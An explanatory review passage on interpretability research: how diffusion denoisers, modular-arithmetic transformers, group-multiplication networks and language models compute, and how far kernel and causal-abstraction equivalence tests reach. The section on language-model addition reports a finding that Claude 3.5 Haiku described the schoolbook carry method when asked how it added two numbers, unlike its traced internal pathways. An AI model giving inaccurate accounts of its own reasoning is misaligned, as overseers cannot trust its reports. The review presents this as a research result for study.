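The simplest rival to patch lookup is a linear regression that predicts each clean pixel from all the noisy pixels. Subtract the average image first, and let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the clean pixels, which records how much each pixel varies and how strongly each pair varies together. In the least-squares formula $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, the inputs are now noisy images. With enough examples, $X^\top X/N$ approaches $C + \sigma^2 I$, because the noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance of each pixel. For all the output pixels together, $X^\top y/N$ approaches $C$, because the noise is unrelated to the clean image. The regression weights are therefore

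$$W = (C+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}C$$

This is known as the Wiener filter. It has the same form as ridge regression, with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ as the penalty. The filter multiplies the input by $v_k/(v_k+\sigma^2)$ along each principal direction of the images, where $v_k$ is the variance of the images in that direction. It keeps directions in which images vary much more than the noise does and suppresses the rest.

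A two-pixel example shows how such a filter becomes local. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. At $\sigma = 1$, the filter estimates each clean pixel as 0.40 times its own noisy value plus 0.24 times its neighbour's. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02, because with little noise a pixel's own value is a good estimate and its neighbour's adds almost nothing. The filter therefore relies on a smaller area as the noise falls, even though it has no built-in limit on which pixels it can use.

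### Where the two rules agree and where they separate

At high noise, the ideal denoiser and the linear filter are almost the same function. Wang and Vastola (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, show this with the approximation $e^s \approx 1+s$ for small $s$, which also linked softmax attention to a gradient step. If $\mu$ is the average training image, both estimates are then approximately

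$$\mu + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,C\,(z-\mu)$$

As the noise falls, they separate. For example, take "images" of a single pixel and a training set with one black image (0) and one white image (1). If the noisy pixel is 0.6, the estimates are:

| Noise level σ | Ideal denoiser | Linear filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| 0.3 | 0.752 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.596 |

At low noise, the ideal denoiser returns the nearest training image, while the linear filter leaves the input almost unchanged. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, tested which of these behaviours a trained network shows. They added a little noise to CIFAR-10 images that were not in the training set. The network returned images that looked much like the originals, whereas the ideal denoiser returned training images that differed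 from them.

Patch lookup also passes this test, because a very small patch nearly always has a close match somewhere in the training data. Lukoianov and colleagues suggest that patch lookup works because shrinking the patches makes it behave like the linear filter. The two rules still differ in the images they can produce. In the one-pixel example, where the training data contain no greys, repeated linear filtering turns random noise into a bell curve of greys centred on 0.5, while patch lookup always ends at black or white.

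Wang and Vastola compared the linear filter with three published networks, trained on CIFAR-10, human faces and animal faces. They measured how well the filter matched the networks' score, $(D-z)/\sigma^2$, which points from the noisy image towards the estimate. The filter explained over 99 per cent of the score's variance at noise levels above 1.08. But this is an easy test at very high noise, because the noisy image $z$ dominates the score. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\sigma = 10$, using a plain grey image as the estimate would also explain about 99 per cent of the variance.

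Whole generation runs are a harder test because small errors can accumulate. From the same starting noise, the linear filter stayed close to the network until the noise level $\sigma$ fell to about 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 on the two sets of faces. The ideal denoiser diverged from the network much earlier, once $\sigma$ fell below about 15. Wang and Vastola also replaced the first 15 to 30 per cent of the generation steps with the linear formula and still got high-quality images. The linear steps set the colours and rough layout, and the network then adds the detail.

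### Data or architecture

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes from the images, in which nearby pixels tend to be similar. This similarity is the only reason the linear filter is local.

They measured how much a network's estimate for one pixel changes when each input pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, these sensitivity maps looked similar for a UNet and for a diffusion transformer, whose attention layers can connect any two parts of an image. Both resembled the linear filter's map. On centred faces, the maps had more complicated shapes that depended on the pixel's position, because features such as the two eyes vary together.

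Their strongest evidence comes from changing the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 image, in a random colour for each image, and trained a new UNet. The pixels in the W now varied together, so each helped to predict the others. At low noise, the network's sensitivity map took on the shape of the W, whereas an ordinary map would have shrunk to a small spot. This shows that the data can make a convolutional network nonlocal.

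The architecture still limits which pixels a network can use, and the data determine which of those are useful. The UNet could learn the W because its output at each pixel can depend on the whole image. A ResNet limited to 17 by 17 pixels could not have used a wider pattern, and Kamb and Ganguli found that the faces it generated were less structured than the UNet's. Lukoianov and colleagues take a similar view in their revised abstract, writing that architectures influence quality but mainly serve to capture the locality in the data.

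### Comparing the rules on the same networks

Lukoianov and colleagues also combined the two rules. Their hybrid uses the linear filter to decide which pixels matter for each output pixel, then compares only those pixels with the training images and takes a similarity-weighted average. It doesn't need a patch size measured from a network. The table shows the average $r^2$ between each rule's images and those of a UNet without attention. The flexible patches come from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024), which independently proposed patch lookup and took the patch shapes from a trained network.

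| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Patch lookup, square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patch lookup, flexible patches | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Linear filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network, different random seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The paper claims that the linear filter outperforms all the earlier lookup methods. By this measure, it did so on faces and digits, but flexible patches did better on CIFAR-10, although the linear filter had a lower squared error there.

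The scores for square patches are far below the 0.85 to 0.96 that Kamb and Ganguli report for the same rule. The two studies used different networks and numbers of steps, and one took medians while the other took averages. They may also define $r^2$ differently. Kamb and Ganguli label their scores as correlations, which ignore errors in overall brightness and contrast, but the negative value in this table means such errors count here. The scores are therefore comparable only within each table.

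The last row scores a second network with the same design and data, which shows how much the rules could still improve. This network matches the first far better than any rule does, especially on digits, where it scores 0.97 and the best rule scores 0.49. The two networks evidently have something in common that neither patches nor correlations explain.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Niedoba and colleagues put the lookup rules into a common framework, in which each rule measures similarity to the training images with a mask that sets how much each pixel counts. Earlier masks were all-or-nothing, so a pixel at the edge of a patch counted as much as one next to the centre. Niedoba and colleagues let the masks vary smoothly and fitted them to a network's outputs, which reduced the error of all three rules they tested on CIFAR-10. In the example they show, the fitted mask resembled the linear filter's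 smooth weights.

The result brings the two accounts closer together, because regression-like weights determine which pixels to compare and the answer comes from training images. But the fitted rule is no longer very simple. The version based on the hybrid has a separate mask of 3,072 weights for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 9.4 million adjustable numbers at every noise level.

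The rules' errors were largest at intermediate noise levels, probably because these levels determine the shapes of objects, which depend on more than correlations between pairs of pixels. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that setting the patch size from the linear filter's radius works well even for moderately large images, but that real images also have longer-range structure that pairwise correlations miss.

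### Larger models

All the image-by-image comparisons above use images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. Large commercial generators use attention and follow text prompts, and many remove noise from a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Kamb and Ganguli restrict their theory to convolutional networks that work on pixels. Lukoianov and colleagues leave more complex architectures and image generation from prompts to future work.

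Wang and Vastola looked at Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model that works on compressed images. Broad outlines appeared before details, as the linear theory predicts. But the match is only qualitative, and many other rules would predict the same order.

Even testing the lookup rule on such a model would be hard. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that computing the ideal denoiser's average over an internet-scale collection of images is infeasible. The paper instead applies patch lookup to a single image and produces new variations of it without training a network. This shows that patch lookup can generate images on its own, but it isn't evidence that large models use it.

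## Arithmetic networks: rules built from waves, and memorised tables

Most of the simple rules in the earlier sections are methods a statistician might have tried anyway. Networks trained on arithmetic can use equally short rules that few people would choose. In the best-known case, a small transformer adds whole numbers by rotating points around a circle.

### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. The sum modulo $P$ is the remainder after dividing the ordinary sum by $P$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

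The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network does something quite different, which is easier to follow modulo 7. To compute 3 + 6 = 2:

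1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. The network represents each point by its cosine and sine, here (−0.90, 0.43) and (0.62, −0.78).
2. Add the angles without ever computing them, using two identities from trigonometry. With $w = 2\pi/7$,

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

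 This gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2.

3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. A similar identity turns this into a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2.
4. Repeat with other frequencies and add up the scores. Frequency 2, for example, doubles all the angles.

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
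| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38, and with two it leads by 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, so the network needs several.

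Steps 1 and 2 amount to multiplying two complex numbers, as *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) points out. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out a similar solution by hand for a simpler network. That solution uses every available frequency, which modulo 7 would give the right answer a score of 3 and every other answer −0.5.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

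Nanda and colleagues began with the weights that turn each number into a list of activations. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significantly present, and the later parts of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the 512 neurons to the outputs consisted almost entirely of a sine and a cosine at each of these five frequencies.

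The activations also fitted this account. Along the ten directions that the output weights use, they were approximately multiples of $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

Nanda and colleagues then used ordinary least squares to fit the network's final scores with five waves, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, one for each key frequency. With five adjustable numbers, the fit explained 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million scores.

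Ablations showed that the network relies on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the predictions clearly worse, while removing any of the others did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 per cent. When the researchers instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

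This is some of the most complete evidence for any network in this field, because the weights, activations and interventions all support the same formula. The evidence is weakest for the products in step 2. A neuron adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU), so it does not directly multiply two numbers. Nanda and colleagues show that the products appear in the neurons' activations, but several different procedures could have produced them.

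### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found two procedures. They call the one above the clock. The other, the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(w(a+b)/2)\\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)\end{pmatrix}$$

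where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (0, 1), (10, 3) and (6, 7) all add up to 1. Their midpoints all lie on the straight line from half past twelve to half past six. Every other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the circle into slices, and the network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint.

Because a midpoint can be on either side of the centre, the network has to ignore its sign. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The pizza therefore doesn't require the network to multiply its inputs. The resulting score is approximately

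$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The right answer scores 0.97 for the pair (0, 1) but only 0.26 for (10, 3). For opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, the midpoint is at the centre of the circle, so every answer scores zero. A clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms. One of their networks had constant attention, so it added the two inputs before passing them to the neurons. When they reduced its input to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent of the time with three. The circles fail on different inputs, so combining them can correct errors.

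A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock and was 100 per cent accurate with three circles. When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these two designs, weak attention generally produced pizzas and strong attention produced clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become clocks.

These two explanations cover a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the researchers' strict test for circular inputs. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

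### Rival explanations for shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. Another is applying one shuffle to five cards and then a second. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the network has to complete the 120 by 120 table of results. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), it trains on 40 per cent of the table and must fill in the remaining 8,640 entries, which are new combinations of shuffles it has already seen.

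Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to such groups. Rotating a point around a circle is the same as multiplying by a small matrix, and mathematicians can also represent shuffles by matrices. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for shuffle $a$, the proposed network scores each answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\left[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right]$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes the shuffle $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the correct combination.

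Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1. To tell whether two shuffles in a row do this, one only needs to check whether the first puts that card in the place from which the second moves a card to place 1.

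A neuron can check this by addition. It assigns the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the same values with reversed signs for the other. The two values add to zero exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

ReLU turns both zero and negative totals into zero, so a single neuron's output does not always distinguish a match from a mismatch. Adding a second neuron with the opposite signs fixes this, and the two together compute an absolute value, as in the pizza. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help the network, even though it was not trained with one. With this change, the average loss across 128 networks fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Reversing the signs for both shuffles had no effect on accuracy,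 as predicted, while reversing them for only one reduced accuracy to zero.

The matrix account does not predict the improvement with absolute values, and Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the neurons, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They explain that the matrix formula had looked right because the network's scores rise and fall with it, but the scores would do the same if the network counted how many cosets the true combination and a candidate answer have in common. The correlation therefore fits both accounts, but the interventions favour the coset account.

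### An attempt at a common description

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the different solutions for modular addition are versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

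A neuron that responds to a wave can provide similar information. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron can pick out all the numbers with a particular remainder after division by 6, which form a coset. Modulo 67, the same wave repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron picks out an approximate coset. Each frequency rules out some answers, and combining several frequencies leaves only one.

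They prove that the required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies modulo 113 have at least a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every other answer. A modulus ten times larger requires about two more frequencies. This fits the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found.

The researchers tested the idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ of the same frequency closely matched the total input to most neurons. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. This is consistent with the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because they measured the neurons' activity after ReLU, which creates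 product terms when applied to a sum of two waves.

McCracken and colleagues therefore have good evidence for a common description of what the neurons respond to. Whether this counts as a common algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm must specify. They compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the waves differently. Their description covers both circuits because it leaves out the steps where they differ. The team also suggests that approximate cosets could explain networks for other groups, but did not test groups between the extremes of modular addition and shuffles.

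In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, claiming that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and examined the neurons' inputs. In a true clock, these inputs would lie on a circle, with all pairs that have the same sum at the same point. In both networks, the inputs filled a flat disc, the pattern that results from adding $E_a$ and $E_b$. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity between the two designs.

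This is strong evidence against the clock account's assumption that ordinary attention finishes the multiplication before the neurons begin. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the computation is the same, because a shared disc does not by itself explain the difference Zhong and colleagues measured between their pizza and clock networks. On a scale where 0 means that only the distance between the inputs affects the right answer's score, and 1 means that the distance has no effect, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock 0.85.

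### A rule the network did not recover

In all these cases, researchers chose a task with a neat mathematical structure. Casper designed his second challenge without one. Like the network of Nanda and colleagues, this was a one-layer transformer that received two whole numbers from 0 to 112, but it had to label each pair 0 or 1. The hidden rule first computes

$$z = 3\,[x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}] - 2\,[y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}] + (\lfloor x^{1.5}\rfloor \bmod 8) - 5$$

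where each square bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not, and $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ rounds down. If $z$ is below −3 and $y$ is below $133 - x$, the rule adds 5.5. The label is 1 if the result is at least zero. For $x = 16$, this gives label 0 when $y$ is 0 or 1, label 1 from 2 to 48, and label 0 from 49 upwards.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who also solved the image challenge, started by fixing the network's attention at its average values. It still labelled 92.7 per cent of all pairs correctly, compared with 98.6 per cent for the full network. Without varying attention, each number makes its own separate contribution to the activations, and only two directions in these activations mattered much. The resulting rule gives label 1 when

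$$u_1(x) + v_1(y) > t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad u_2(x) + v_2(y) > t_2$$

Here $u_1$, $v_1$, $u_2$ and $v_2$ are tables that hold one learned value for each number, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are cutoffs. The tables contain about 450 values, far fewer than the 12,769 labels, so the network has compressed the pattern as well as memorised it. The rule agreed with the full network on 91.5 per cent of pairs. In a causal scrubbing test like the one for the image classifier, the full network still labelled 94.1 per cent of pairs correctly.

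They concluded that nobody could read the original rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it. Casper accepted the solution with a reservation, since he had asked for the rule. Tasks like modular addition had encouraged the idea that networks generally learn neat programs, and he takes this result as evidence against it.

Another researcher later examined the same network and disputed the claim that it had no coherent algorithm. In each row of labels, where $x$ is fixed and $y$ runs from 0 to 112, the label changes at most twice, so only six patterns are possible: always 0, always 1, and four with one or two changes. In this account, some neurons push towards one label from the left or right end of the row, while others push towards label 1 along the whole row. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's labels.

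This researcher also found that averaging all eight attention heads preserved about 93 per cent of the network's labels, while averaging only six preserved 98.9 per cent. The two heads left unaveraged seem to carry information about $y$.

The two accounts overlap. The row patterns explain how neurons combine information but not how the network finds where each row changes label, which it seems to do using learned values for individual numbers. The later author suggested such a mixture but said they were unsure whether the explanation was correct. The tables have passed a stricter test, while the row account explains more of what attention does. Neither account recovers the square roots and remainders in Casper's rule.

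### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text, usually alongside everything else. Transformers trained only on longer sums fall between them and the networks above. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found that these transformers split the work by digit and use different procedures for different positions.

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models solve arithmetic with many partial rules. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and each neuron promotes the answers that fit its pattern. The correct answer gets the most support from the neurons combined, though no single neuron determines it.

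In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that circles around while moving steadily in one direction. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal notation, and the steady movement corresponds to the number's size. The researchers argue that the models add numbers using a version of the clock method, and they used interventions to show that the helix affects the answers.

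These findings may describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a partial rule, and its response is also a wave that repeats every ten numbers. The clock account is the stronger claim, because it requires the waves to combine in a particular way.

In the same year, Anthropic's researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer. Another worked like a memorised addition table for final digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the final digits and carrying the 1.

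## What tests of equivalence can and cannot establish

Researchers first explained the networks that combine shuffles in terms of matrix multiplication, and later in terms of cosets. Both explanations fitted the networks' scores. The most general proofs of equivalence cannot show which explanation is right for a particular network, because they apply to nearly every trained network.

### Every network as a kernel machine

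Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that any model trained by gradient descent, whatever its design, in effect compares a new input with its training examples. A kernel machine predicts

$$\hat y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

where $K$ measures the similarity between the query $x$ and training example $x_i$, each $a_i$ is a fixed weight and $b$ is a constant. Unlike the weights in a kernel smoother, these can be negative and need not add up to 1.

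The proof follows a single prediction through training. If the training steps are infinitely small, the parameters $w$ move against the gradient of the loss, $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. As they move, the prediction $f(x)$ for the query changes too. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i L'_i\;\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)$$

Here $L'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's prediction for it. For squared error, it is the prediction minus the right answer. The dot product is large when the parameter changes that would raise the prediction for $x_i$ would also raise the prediction for $x$, so it works as a measure of similarity. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

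$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{start}}(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i\;\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)\,dt$$

Domingos defines the kernel $K(x,x_i)$ as the integral of the dot product alone. The weight $a_i$ is then the average of $-L'_i$ during training, with moments counted more heavily when $x$ and $x_i$ were more similar.

For example, suppose the model $\hat y = wx$ starts at $w = 0$ and is trained on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The gradient of the prediction with respect to $w$ is $x$, so the similarity is $x\,x_i$ throughout training. The errors start at 2 and 4, shrink at the same rate, and add up to 0.4 and 0.8 over training. The final prediction is therefore $0.4 \times 1x + 0.8 \times 2x = 2x$, which is the least-squares line.

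In a deep network, the gradients change during training, so the average that defines $a_i$ depends on the query, as Domingos acknowledges. This is a serious departure from a kernel machine, because a formula whose weights can change with every query could produce any function. Domingos also gives a version that moves the errors into the kernel and gives every example the same weight. But that kernel depends on the errors for $x_i$ and not on those for $x$, so swapping the two points can change its value, whereas a true kernel is symmetric. The kernel also depends on the path the parameters took, so nobody can compute it without first training the network.

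In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues make the objection about symmetry to a similar formula from 2021 and derive a version that is exact for training steps of ordinary size. For each step, they fix the training examples' gradients at their values at the start of the step, because those values determined the step, and average the query's gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The trained model is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per training step, provided that it gave the same output for every input before training.

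The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training. Bell and colleagues meet this condition for classifiers by treating the logarithm of each class's probability as the model's output. The usual loss is minus the log-probability of the right class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. Every training example then has the same weight, and the kernel contains everything specific to the network.

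On a small network that sorted points into three classes, the formula reproduced the outputs to within rounding error. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, it matched the outputs closely when the researchers averaged the query's gradient over 200 points per step, but much less closely when they used a single point, as in earlier work. In the three-class problem, the kernel values did not follow ordinary distance from the query, even though the outputs matched. The kernel is also not unique, because a different route between the same parameter settings gives another kernel with identical outputs.

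Domingos concludes that deep networks essentially memorise their training data, and he doubts that they discover new ways to represent it. But training shapes the kernel, so the kernel can include whatever representation the network has learned. Bell and colleagues interpret their results this way. They think a network mostly transforms the space of inputs, after which only a trivial calculation remains.

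The equivalence also runs in the other direction, since nearest neighbours can itself be a small network. The squared distance from $x$ to a stored example is $\|x\|^2 - 2x_i^\top x + \|x_i\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every example. The nearest example is therefore the one with the highest value of

$$x_i^\top x - \tfrac12\|x_i\|^2$$

which is a weighted sum plus a constant, so one neuron per example can compute it. For the stored points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 5) and a query of 2.6, the three neurons give 2.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The third is highest, so the network returns 5. Cho's layers with a softmax extend this to more neighbours.

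These results hold regardless of what a network has learned. If gradient descent produced one network that had only memorised its sums and another that added by rotating points around a circle, both would be kernel machines. Their kernels would differ, but describing how would still require reverse engineering the networks.

### Simplified networks that match only on familiar data

Tests on a particular network can distinguish memorised sums from rotations, but they also have weaknesses. Most explanations start from a simplified version of the network, for instance one that keeps only the directions along which its activations vary most. This version may behave like the original on ordinary data but differently on other inputs.

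In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers trained to close brackets correctly. The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a distant bracket, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The trained networks did this perfectly on familiar arrangements of brackets and almost perfectly on new ones. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the networks were right about 75 per cent of the time.

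The researchers then reduced the keys and queries in the second attention layer, which finds the matching bracket, to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new arrangements, the original still got almost everything right but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

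Another simplification caused the opposite mistake. It put all the attention on the bracket with the highest score instead of spreading it over several brackets. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for one attention head that seemed to work like an induction head, copying words from earlier in the code. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries to 16 dimensions, predictions of repeated words matched the original model's 75 per cent of the time on Java and as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

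One likely cause is that a quantity can matter a great deal and still account for little of the variation in the activations. In the 2024 paper *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. A high share of explained variance, such as the 90 per cent for the two-dimensional plot of Casper's image classifier, is therefore weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

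Friedman and colleagues suggest that choosing the dimensions from a wider range of data might narrow some of the gaps. That requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar inputs matter.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may match a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers asked which steps the network uses and where.

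They first looked for circuits by cutting every possible sub-network out of the original and running it alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps that fitted the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for each inside the network by copying activations between runs. The formula "A or B, but not both" has the intermediate step "A and B", which is 0 for the inputs (1, 0) and 1 for the inputs (1, 1). If certain neurons carry that step, copying their activations from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) should change the output from 1 to 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted output. The researchers found 159 ways to match neurons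 to a formula with a perfect score, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. The number fell when a network had to learn more logical operations at once, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

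The problem is probably smaller than these counts suggest. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few inputs on which rival explanations could make different predictions. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But the problem remained in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers and could not search the earlier ones.

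Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that works for that purpose. Someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs needs stricter tests. Choosing the simplest candidate is not enough, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron. They suggest, among other things, requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Causal scrubbing partly does this by swapping the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

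### Causal abstraction with a flexible map

Causal abstraction means using such swaps to match a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables. A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often describe the activations $h$ in new coordinates $\varphi(h)$. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into activations. They train the map $\varphi$ so that the swaps have the effects expected from the algorithm. In the standard version, $\varphi$ is a rotation, so each coordinate corresponds to a direction in activation space.

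Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function, this test is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activations in each layer.
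- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The idea behind the proof comes from the second condition. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify each input individually and turn each swapped state into whichever activations give the required output. The map then performs the computation that passing the test is supposed to show in the network.

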